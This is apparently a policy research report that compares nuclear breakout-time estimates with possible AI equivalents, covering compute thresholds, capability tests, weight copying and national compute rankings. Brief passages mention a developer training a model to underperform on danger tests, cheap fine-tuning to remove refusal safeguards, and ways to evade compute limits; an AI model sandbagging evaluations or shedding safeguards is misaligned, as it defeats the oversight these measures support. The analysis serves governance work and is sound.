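| 1945 | Soviet Union | 4 | Weapon |
| 1946 | United Kingdom | 6 | Weapon |
| 1954 | France | 6 | Weapon |
| 1955 | China | 9 | Weapon |
| 1958 | Israel | 15 | Weapon |
| 1964 | India | 10 | Weapon |
| 1970 | Libya | 33 | Abandoned |
| 1970 | South Korea | 8 | Abandoned |
| 1972 | Pakistan | 18 | Weapon |
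| 1974 | South Africa | 5 | Weapon |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | 13 | Abandoned |
| 1978 | Brazil | 12 | Abandoned |
| 1980 | North Korea | 29 | Weapon |
| 1982 | Iraq | 9 | Abandoned |
| 1985 | Iran | 26 so far | Uncertain |
| 2001 | Syria | 6 | Abandoned |

The time to a bomb runs from when leaders decide to pursue one to the first successful test, or to deployment if a country deploys weapons without testing them. Some of these dates are debatable. The chart implies that Israel had no weapon until about 1973, which makes the early average 7.6 years. Most historians now prefer the late 1960s, which would lower the average to about seven.

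The choice of 1970 as the cut-off hardly matters. No project started between 1965 and 1969, so any cut-off in those years gives the same result. With a cut-off of 1975, nine of the 12 earlier projects succeeded, compared with one of the five later ones.

The evidence for a falling success rate is stronger than the evidence for longer projects. If success were unrelated to starting date, all seven unsuccessful projects would be among the last ten about 0.6 percent of the time. The 17-year average comes from only three projects, and one of them, South Africa's, was faster than Britain's or France's. Three projects picked at random from the ten successful ones would average at least 17 years about 7 percent of the time.

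Hymans started from a widely used list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He removed Argentina, because he concluded from his own research that it never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia and Syria. These changes lowered the success rate of later projects from three in nine to three in ten.

The bigger question is which countries count as dedicated. Hymans suspects that Singh and Way classed Yugoslavia as only exploring the idea because its project failed, even though President Tito had ordered a bomb in 1974. Other failures, including early ones, could have been left off the list for the same reason. Nazi Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan are missing because scholars generally judge that they only explored the option. If all four counted, seven of ten early projects and three of 11 later ones would have succeeded. The gap would still be large, but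 chance alone would produce one at least as large about 6 percent of the time. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, also counts 17 weapons programmes and ten successes, out of 31 countries that at least explored the possibility.

### Forecasts that were too short

Engineers have often expected much faster progress. Hymans quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who wrote in a 2009 book that any well-industrialised and determined country would need less than three years to build a bomb. None of the 17 projects was that fast. The United States took three years with wartime resources.

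In 1977, Wohlstetter's team estimated that Pakistan and Brazil could each have a bomb within four years. Pakistan had already been working on one for five years and, by Hymans's dating, needed another 13. Brazil started in 1978 and gave up after 12 years. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate assumed that both countries would separate plutonium, whereas Pakistan first succeeded with enriched uranium. But the team had called its figures rough approximations based on American experience, which neither country matched.

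A later model had the same weakness. Sagan describes a 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues that broke a first uranium weapons project into 196 tasks. The study estimated that producing a batch of six weapons would take six and a half years, or five in a crash programme. But the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that countries had taken an average of 14 years just to produce significant quantities of enriched uranium with centrifuges. The average for reprocessing was ten years.

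These averages aren't reliable forecasts either. They combine advanced and developing countries, some of which were in no hurry. Sagan also notes that Harney's model includes 40 weeks to finalise the design and 24 weeks to check the speed of the gun mechanism, steps that a country content with a crude bomb could shorten. The model could therefore overestimate how long a desperate government would take. It could also underestimate the time a badly organised government would need.

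### Why did later projects do worse?

Hymans blames bad management. Building a bomb requires large numbers of scientists and engineers to solve difficult problems together, and they do this best when they control their own work. Strong, rule-bound institutions make it hard for leaders to interfere. Under what he calls "neopatrimonial" government, where one leader's wishes override the rules, leaders interfere easily and reward loyalty over competence. Most of the early projects were in countries with strong institutions, and most of the later ones were in neopatrimonial countries.

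Libya is Hymans's clearest example. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an industrial centrifuge plant from the Khan network, and it also obtained a bomb design. Much of the equipment was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to remove it after Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. China looks like an exception, because it tested a bomb three years ahead of its target despite being poor and under Mao's erratic rule. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists from political interference.

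In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), reviewers of the book agreed that management matters but disagreed about how much. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani puts more weight on Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled people, and asks why the same government succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Fuhrmann adds that the Soviet Union was also neopatrimonial, yet had the second-fastest bomb project in history.

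Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional managers can overcome. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can always credit a success in a badly governed country to a good manager. He agrees that scholars need more direct and less subjective measures of institutions.

There are several other possible causes:

- **Export controls and inspections.** Hymans argues that these were feeble until the early 1990s, long after the slowdown began. Sagan gives them more credit, because they tightened over time and so affected late starters most. Governments can also apply pressure in other ways. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of weapons largely to the interaction of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", and the Belfer Center at Harvard notes that civilian nuclear programmes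 make a country easier to watch and more vulnerable to sanctions.
- **Air strikes and war.** Iraq's project ended with the 1991 Gulf War and Syria's apparently with an Israeli air strike in 2007. Leaving both out raises the later success rate only to three in eight. Bombing can also backfire, and Hymans thinks Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor prompted Iraq's secret weapons project.
- **Sabotage.** This has interrupted Iran's programme several times, but Iran is only one of the seven countries that didn't succeed.
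- **Money.** Poverty alone is a poor explanation. By Hymans's figures, the successful countries had an average income per person of $3,773 when they started, compared with $5,520 for the unsuccessful ones.
- **Determination.** Fuhrmann notes that the United States was fighting a world war, while Brazil's need for a bomb declined as its security improved. Hymans tried to allow for this by including only dedicated projects, though he accepts that commitment varied even among those.

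Seventeen cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as many of the causes changed at about the same time. The management theory is still a good reason not to apply the 17-year average to every country. Chase, another reviewer, infers that advanced countries such as Japan and South Korea would be among the most likely to succeed, and might do so relatively quickly.

### Predicting who would try

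A government that wants to stop a bomb also needs to know which countries intend to build one. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored close to 200 judgements about intent that US intelligence agencies made from 1957 to 1966 in National Intelligence Estimates, their formal joint assessments. About 80 percent of the judgements were correct.

The estimates normally covered the next ten years. Miller counted an estimate that gave a country better than even odds of seeking nuclear weapons as correct if the country did so in that period, and one that gave lower odds as correct if it did not. He left out 54 judgements that were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might".

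The first four rows below come from the study's online appendix. The last row, calculated from the same figures, shows how often someone would have been right by always predicting that the country would not seek weapons.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements scored | 43 | 156 |
| Correct overall | 49% | 87% |
| Correct when predicting that a country would seek weapons | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
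| Correct when predicting that it would not | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |
| Correct if the answer had always been "no" | 58% | 64% |

In the 1950s the analysts would have been more accurate if they had never predicted proliferation. They repeatedly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. By the 1960s they were predicting proliferation much less often and were usually right when they did.

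Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their mistakes. The CIA reviewed its 1958 estimate in 1960, and accuracy improved most for countries that the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958. Other explanations fit less well. President Kennedy gave the subject more attention, but accuracy had jumped by 1960, before he took office. The estimates improved for American allies, while new spy satellites mostly photographed other countries. The share of vague judgements didn't rise, so the analysts weren't just avoiding difficult predictions. The improvement lasted, and 89 percent of the judgements in a 1974 estimate were correct.

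An overall percentage can hide the errors that matter most, because it gives a wrong judgement about Israel the same weight as a right one about Denmark. Judgements about Israel became less accurate after 1958, and in 1961 a US government committee investigated why the agencies had been slow to detect Israel's weapons programme. *On the Accuracy*, an older article about National Intelligence Estimates, argues that a meaningful score should count only the important judgements, but people disagree about which those are.

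These scores measure judgements about intent, so they don't show that the agencies could predict how long a bomb would take. One result in the appendix suggests that timing was harder to judge. After allowing for other differences, judgements that gave a more specific period than the usual ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, partly because a narrower prediction is easier to get wrong.

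The false alarms of the 1950s also fit a wider pattern. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

### Can a breakout estimate be wrong?

A breakout estimate is harder to check than a prediction about intent, because it describes how fast a country could move if it tried, and most countries don't try. For more than three years, US officials put Iran's breakout time at about a week. Iran did not break out, which is just as consistent with a true breakout time of three months.

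Even a real attempt might not show whether an estimate was right. Many published estimates are minimums, so a faster attempt would prove them wrong, but analysts could blame a slower one on accidents or caution. Estimates of the time to a device have the same problem. In January 2013 Israeli intelligence put the earliest date for an Iranian bomb at 2015 or 2016. Hymans saw this as further evidence of Iran's slow progress, because previous Israeli estimates had given an earlier date. Iran built no bomb in those years, but it accepted limits on its programme in 2015, so the estimate may have been right about what Iran could have done.

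Iraq is the closest case to a historical test. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it launched a crash programme to build one bomb within a few months, using a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied for civilian use. According to Hymans, the effort ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. Breakout time measures how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb, but Iraq already had that material and still could not build a weapon quickly.

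It is less clear how long Iraq would have needed to make its own uranium. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have had a bomb from such material by 1994 at the earliest if nobody had interfered. Hymans thinks Iraq would have needed longer than that, while Sagan stresses that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than the CIA had thought before the war. Both could be right if the CIA's estimate was too long and the IAEA's too short. Nobody can check either estimate because the war ended the project.

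Analysts can still test the assumptions behind an estimate. Suppose they assume that each of Iran's 5,060 permitted centrifuges produces 1 SWU a year. The centrifuges should then produce about 108 kg of uranium a month, enriched to 3.67 percent for reactor fuel, with tails of 0.4 percent. If inspectors find only 85 kg, the average machine is delivering 0.79 SWU a year. Output above the expected amount would show that the assumed capacity was too low, but output below it is weaker evidence that the assumption was too high, because the operator may be holding the machines back.

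Predictions can also be checked against how fast Iran has installed centrifuges in the past. After the June 2025 attacks, CSIS allowed six weeks for Iran to install nine cascades, or roughly 1,500 centrifuges if each cascade has about 170. Iran installed about 6,000 in the year to November 2013, and at that pace 1,500 would take three months. Iran might work faster in an emergency, but an analyst who assumes it would should explain why.

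The history of whole weapons projects is a less direct test of predictions, because few of the countries were already close to a bomb when they started. Hymans notes that only India had ready access to separated fissile material when its project began, and India still took ten years to test a device. Its leaders had reservations about going nuclear, so those ten years don't show how fast India could have moved. But the delay is evidence against any forecast that treats having the material as a sign that a bomb will soon follow.

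## What would count as a dangerous threshold in an AI version of the measure?

A time measure for AI could end at a threshold of training compute, a score on a test for one dangerous capability, or the point where AI can automate AI research. None of these works as well as the significant quantity does for uranium. Outsiders can estimate training compute, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. A capability is more closely tied to the danger, but it is harder to observe, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

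### A limit on training compute

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists the thresholds now in law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower ones for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

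| Operations in training | Where the limit appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | Developers need approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | The same treaty | Training is illegal |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes a "systemic risk", which the developer can rebut |
| 10²⁶ | Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a draft federal law | The model counts as a "frontier model", subject to safety rules |

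The limits differ partly because they have different purposes. The laws identify models that deserve extra scrutiny, while the treaty would stop training well short of anything dangerous. The choice of limit greatly affects a time measure, because a state with a fixed set of chips needs 100 times as long to reach 10²⁶ operations as 10²⁴. By comparison, estimates of the uranium needed for a simple bomb differ by a factor of only two or three.

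A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute is a poor marker of danger because dozens of commercial models will probably cross it. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had reached 10²⁶ when the US government first used it in 2023, and Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. Hooker (2024) also points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that policymakers never justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower number.

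Inspectors could estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed, how fully the developer uses them and how long training lasts. Under the treaty, states would locate existing chips, track new ones and ban any group more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that an H100 in use averages 30 percent of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would reach the treaty's lower limit in 24 days but would need more than six years to reach the upper one. A hidden group of the largest permitted size could therefore break the rule that training above the lower limit must be monitored, but it would be too slow to be a practical way to break the ban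 on training above the upper limit.

A developer could evade the limit by splitting the training among several small groups of chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats advances in this technique as one of the main threats to such a treaty. Other methods get more capability out of less training:

- **Running the model for longer.** Existing laws count the compute used in training and ignore the compute used to run the finished model, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). It suggests that a capability which normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts. This has limits, however. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much running time.
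- **Distillation.** A small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Most rules count only the small model's training.
- **Training in reasoning.** OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's initial training.

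### A score on a test of one danger

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes using a compute limit only to decide which models need testing. Independent testers would then check those models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has already shown that the cybersecurity danger is real. Maldonado also wants the law to define frontier models by their capabilities.

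In principle this is a better end point than compute, because it stays the same however the developer reaches it. But the test would have to specify which tools the model can use, how long it can run and how much human help it gets. Epoch AI notes that access to web search or a programming environment can greatly improve a model's performance without further training. A model below the line could therefore cross it within a month because someone had written better software around it.

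It is also unclear which score would indicate danger. Barnett argues that tests often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation specified its measurement methods and threshold definitions far less fully than its other parts. Because test scores are hard to interpret, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a proxy until researchers understand AI safety better.

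Analysts can test a model only if its developer hands it over, which a state with a secret programme would not do. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test. Even an accurate test comes late, as a nuclear test does, because the model already exists. A capability could still be the end point of a time measure, since breakout time also ends with something that doesn't exist yet. But analysts would need another way to estimate how far off the capability was, and test scores don't rise by a known amount for each unit of work.

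### The ability to automate AI research

Several writers treat the ability to do AI research as the most important threshold, because an AI that has it might soon produce models with all the other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full version, recursive self-improvement, in which a system can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic had not reached that point when it published the article in June 2026. Barnett sets a lower threshold and counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a catastrophically harmful successor.

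*AI breakout time*, a blog post from September 2026, borrows directly from the Iran agreement. Its end point is either full recursive self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological weapons attacks, and it proposes pausing AI development to keep everyone at least two to three years away from both. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which models military strikes on data centres, uses a target amount of compute that corresponds to either an AI able to outperform human researchers or superintelligence.

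AI could become able to automate research without any physical change, so most of the evidence would be inside the companies. Anthropic reports that its engineers now deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that may not mean eight times as much progress. Outsiders would learn more if independent evaluators worked inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, as Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes. Banks sometimes have embedded supervisors like this. A government hiding a programme would be unlikely to admit such evaluators, and Amodei acknowledges that it would be difficult to check whether authoritarian states were complying.

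Automation is also gradual, so the line is hard to draw. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). A company could avoid such a rule by deciding that its latest model was only a minor improvement.

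The delay would also achieve less than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If a slightly weaker model is nearly as useful, there may be no single model that marks the threshold. Analysts could choose a definite point, such as AI doubling the speed of research or replacing human researchers altogether, but those two points could be far apart.

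### Which features of uranium does AI share?

Analysts can calculate breakout time because enrichment has four convenient features. AI clearly has only the first.

| What makes breakout time calculable | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| A scarce physical input | Yes, advanced chips |
| An amount of work fixed by physics | No, the compute needed for a capability keeps falling |
| A well-understood process | Only in part, because developers can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do |
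| Material that each weapon uses up | No, the same weights can run in many places at once |

Chips may be even easier to control at the source than centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on one company. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *AI breakout time* puts ASML's output at about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Chips are harder to find once sold, and border guards can't detect them by their radiation as they can uranium.

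The comparison starts to fail at the second feature. Better centrifuges don't reduce the separative work a bomb requires, but Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. That requirement would fall to 10²⁴, the treaty's upper limit, in a little over four years at the slow rate and in under 14 months at the fast rate.

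Analysts can try to correct for this with "effective compute", which counts an operation for more as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider it a highly promising measure. But the correction depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ by a factor of 20. A state might also keep its best methods secret. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict chips and also research on algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research. Inspectors could interview many of those people, but can't measure what they know.

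As for the process, the operator of an enrichment plant knows in advance what the plant will produce. AI developers know how to train a larger model, but Hooker argues that they have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. *AI breakout time* adds that each new model speeds up work on the next one, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't help to build centrifuges. Enrichment also gets faster towards the end, but by a calculable amount, and nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

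### Copying a finished model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, whereas a second bomb needs another batch of uranium. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Copying therefore lets a state skip the slowest part of the work. Suppose a country would need three years to train a dangerous model with its own chips. If a foreign company published the weights of such a model, the country could have the capability within days, and so could every other country with a few suitable chips. If the weights were stolen instead, only the thief would gain the capability that quickly. How soon a theft might happen depends on the company's security and the thief's skill, not on how many chips the thief's country owns.

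States have also copied nuclear secrets, but with much less effect. Libya obtained a bomb design but never made the uranium for it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that information about weapons design is often not enough for a state to get the bomb, whereas published weights would let someone with moderate expertise avoid the huge cost of training. Stealing a finished model is more like stealing weapons-grade uranium, except that the owner still has the model afterwards. Checking for missing material, as nuclear inspectors do, would therefore not reveal the theft.

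A state also can't easily prove that it has given a model up. Training normally creates many copies on many chips, and Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. By contrast, Iran could ship its uranium abroad, where inspectors could weigh it. Even without the weights, a competitor can quickly get to within one or two generations of a leading model by training its own model on the leading one's answers, according to *AI breakout time*.

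Chips still limit what a state can do with a copied model. A state with a few dozen chips can run only a few copies, while automating AI research on a large scale would probably take many copies, plus chips for experiments. A chip count might therefore be more useful for estimating how much a state could do with a dangerous model than for estimating how soon it could get one.

### Can compute stand in for fissile material?

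The best-known case for compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, who rate it against the other inputs to AI and against the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to deny to others | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to quantify | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
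| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues build on this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), proposing that each state account for all its large-scale use of AI chips, much as states account for nuclear material. They argue that this would be less intrusive than tracking electricity or algorithms.

The ratings are persuasive about which input to watch, but Sastry and colleagues rate the trained model itself as hard to detect and hard to quantify. In their comparison, chips correspond to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and trained models to enriched uranium. Inspectors can measure the machines in both cases, but only uranium can also be weighed and sampled.

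Hooker objects that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. The essay's examples include Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights that easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model trained on more data can use as much compute as a larger one. But the broader point has held up well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to this approach, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes initial training compute as an early metric that has become less informative as other kinds of training and longer running times have come to matter more.

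Defenders of compute limits mostly make a weaker claim than the one critics attack. Heim and Koessler want a first filter that identifies models for closer study, supplemented by capability tests. Epoch AI still sees value in that role because the most capable models will probably still be among those that use the most compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. Errors are easier to tolerate in a filter than in a time measure, because a filter that catches 20 harmless models only wastes some of regulators' effort, while a wrong end point makes every time estimate based on it wrong.

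Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models, combined with an index of several kinds of risk. The moving threshold would suit a regulator with limited staff, but it would be a bad end point for a measure of breakout time, because a state could become much more dangerous without getting any closer to the threshold if the threshold rose just as fast.

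Compute can therefore serve the same purpose as separative work in a breakout estimate, as a measure of how much a state's machines can do. The threshold itself has to be a capability. To convert compute into capability, analysts would have to estimate algorithmic efficiency and revise that estimate at least every year.

### No visible step from 5 to 90 percent

A state has to enrich reactor-grade uranium further to make it weapons-grade. Inspectors can detect the higher enrichment level, which is a warning because few civilian activities need it.

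AI may have no equivalent step. Sastry and colleagues note that enriched uranium has a narrower range of possible uses than a highly capable model. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank fix them or a criminal exploit them. A company that trains a model to write better code may make it better at both fixing and exploiting flaws, without intending the second.

Safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests often separate the two uses. A state that holds the weights can weaken these safeguards with further training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the initial training. The state might need no further training if the safeguards were never added or if better tools were enough. The last step could therefore be too small for anyone monitoring large data centres to notice.

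Biological weapons are a partial exception, because someone with a model's help would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Meeting these requirements is comparable to weaponization in the nuclear case, and it leaves some evidence outside the computer. Cyberattacks and AI research leave much less evidence, because both can run on the same chips that serve ordinary customers.

The most visible sign might be a change in how a state uses its chips, such as moving half of them from serving customers to AI research. Inspectors could look for that under the kind of accounting Baker and colleagues propose. Barnett suggests checking chips that run finished models either by detecting forbidden kinds of work or by confirming that the chips run only approved models. But with the first check, inspectors would have to distinguish a company's normal work on its next product from a state's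 attempt to break out, and the second fails if an approved model already has the dangerous capability.

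## What do data on states' AI compute and talent show, and what would an index miss?

The United States ranks first and China second on most measures, but the gap in computing capacity ranges from almost nothing to about 14 to 1, depending on what analysts count. The data cover other states in much less detail. An index built from these data would miss computing power that a state rents, smuggles or could seize.

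### Computing capacity

The closest counterpart to a list of enrichment plants is a register of large computing sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. It includes systems that had AI chips on a single campus and, when they first ran, at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips. The United States had about 75 percent of the performance in the register and China 15 percent. In a later version, charted in Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, the US share is 77.6 percent and China's is 10.8 percent.

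Fuhrmann and Tkach tried to find every enrichment and reprocessing plant in the world, including tiny laboratories, whereas this register covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the national shares are still broadly representative, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as minimums because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The entry rule also gets stricter as the leading systems grow, and their performance doubles every nine months, so a state that slowly built up many modest sites might never appear.

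Customs records offer wider coverage, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In October 2026 Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reported that the American share of new capacity had reached 78 percent in the first half of the year. China had about 18 percent by number of chips, but its chips were less powerful on average. Chip counts therefore need to be adjusted for computing power, just as centrifuge counts need to be adjusted for SWU ratings.

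Analysts usually convert every chip into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* does this by comparing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform with the figure for Nvidia's H100. The conversion suits training better than running finished models. China bought almost 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only about 224,000 H100s. But according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. The usual unit could therefore understate how many copies of a stolen model China could run.

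Two other counts show how much the choice of unit matters. University of Oxford researchers surveyed nine cloud companies and found 132 "cloud regions" with AI chips, each a cluster of large data centres, in 33 countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, and that 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead counts computing power by its owner's nationality. Five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's total, and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent.

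| Unit | Coverage | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips | Nine cloud companies | 2025 | 26 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Performance of large AI sites | 10–20% of world capacity | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Computing power, by location | Customs and production data | Since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| Computing power, by owner | Chips from leading designers, except smuggled ones | End of 2025 | Over 70% | Just over 5% | About 14 |

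The cloud-region count makes China look almost equal to the United States because a small region counts the same as a huge one. The list of nuclear plants has the same flaw. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* errs in the other direction. It counts data centres rather than AI chips, and puts the United States at 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country.

### Skilled researchers

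Talent trackers mostly count researchers who publish academic papers. The best-known tracker began with 675 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to a December 2025 Carnegie Endowment study that updates that sample, the tracker uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin and records the workplace separately.

Counting top AI researchers by where they work favours the United States, while counting them by where they studied favours China. In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, a 2023 update, the United States was the top destination for these researchers and had 60 percent of the leading AI institutions. People with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75 percent of the top researchers at US institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports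 that nine of the ten universities that educated the most authors at the 2025 conference were Chinese. The share of China-educated researchers who stayed in China had more than doubled since 2019.

A measure of latency should count researchers in the country where they work, since a government can most easily recruit people who are already there. It would still miss researchers abroad who might return home in a crisis. It would also miss engineers who run large training projects but never publish, and they may matter more than the researchers who do.

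Samples of this size can't rank smaller states. If a country employs 0.2 percent of the world's top researchers, a random sample of 675 would contain one or two on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Larger datasets have other gaps. The one described in Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* covers around 800,000 people in 115 countries, but not China.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that China leads in publications, citations and patents, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. Figures per head are a poor guide to latency, because the number of people a training project needs doesn't depend on the country's population.

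### Who would score too high, and who too low?

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines all this into one score. It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, according to Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*. The indicators include journal articles, private investment and AI laws passed. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) reports that an expert panel sets the weights. In the 2024 edition, India came fourth and the United Arab Emirates fifth. In the 2025 edition, India came third with 21.59, behind the United States with 78.60 and China with 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Stanford plans another update by the end of 2026.

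This is a surrogate index, much like the industrial ones that gave Colombia the maximum score for nuclear capability. A country can raise its score by passing AI laws, which don't help anyone train a model. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. India therefore ranked third while doing almost none of the frontier training that matters most for latency. India might still be able to train a leading model, but its score is little evidence of that. Stanford designed the tool to compare whole AI sectors, so reading it as a measure of latency would be a mistake.

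The opposite error is to give a low score to a state that has few chips but could rent them. A 10²⁶-operation training run lasting 100 days would need about 39,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent commercially. The run would need less than half a percent of them, and one ten times larger would need about 4 percent. A rich state with no large data centre could therefore rank near the bottom on compute and still train a large model, if it had the engineers and cloud companies agreed to rent it the chips.

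### Whose chips are they?

One data centre can belong to three countries at once. ByteDance, a Chinese company, uses a large cluster that the American company Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. Each way of coding gives a different answer:

| Case | By location | By owner or operator | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's chips in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company | Malaysia | United States | China |
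| An American company's chips in Norway, for its own use | Norway | United States | United States |
| Chips smuggled into China through Malaysia | China, but Malaysia on paper | China | China |

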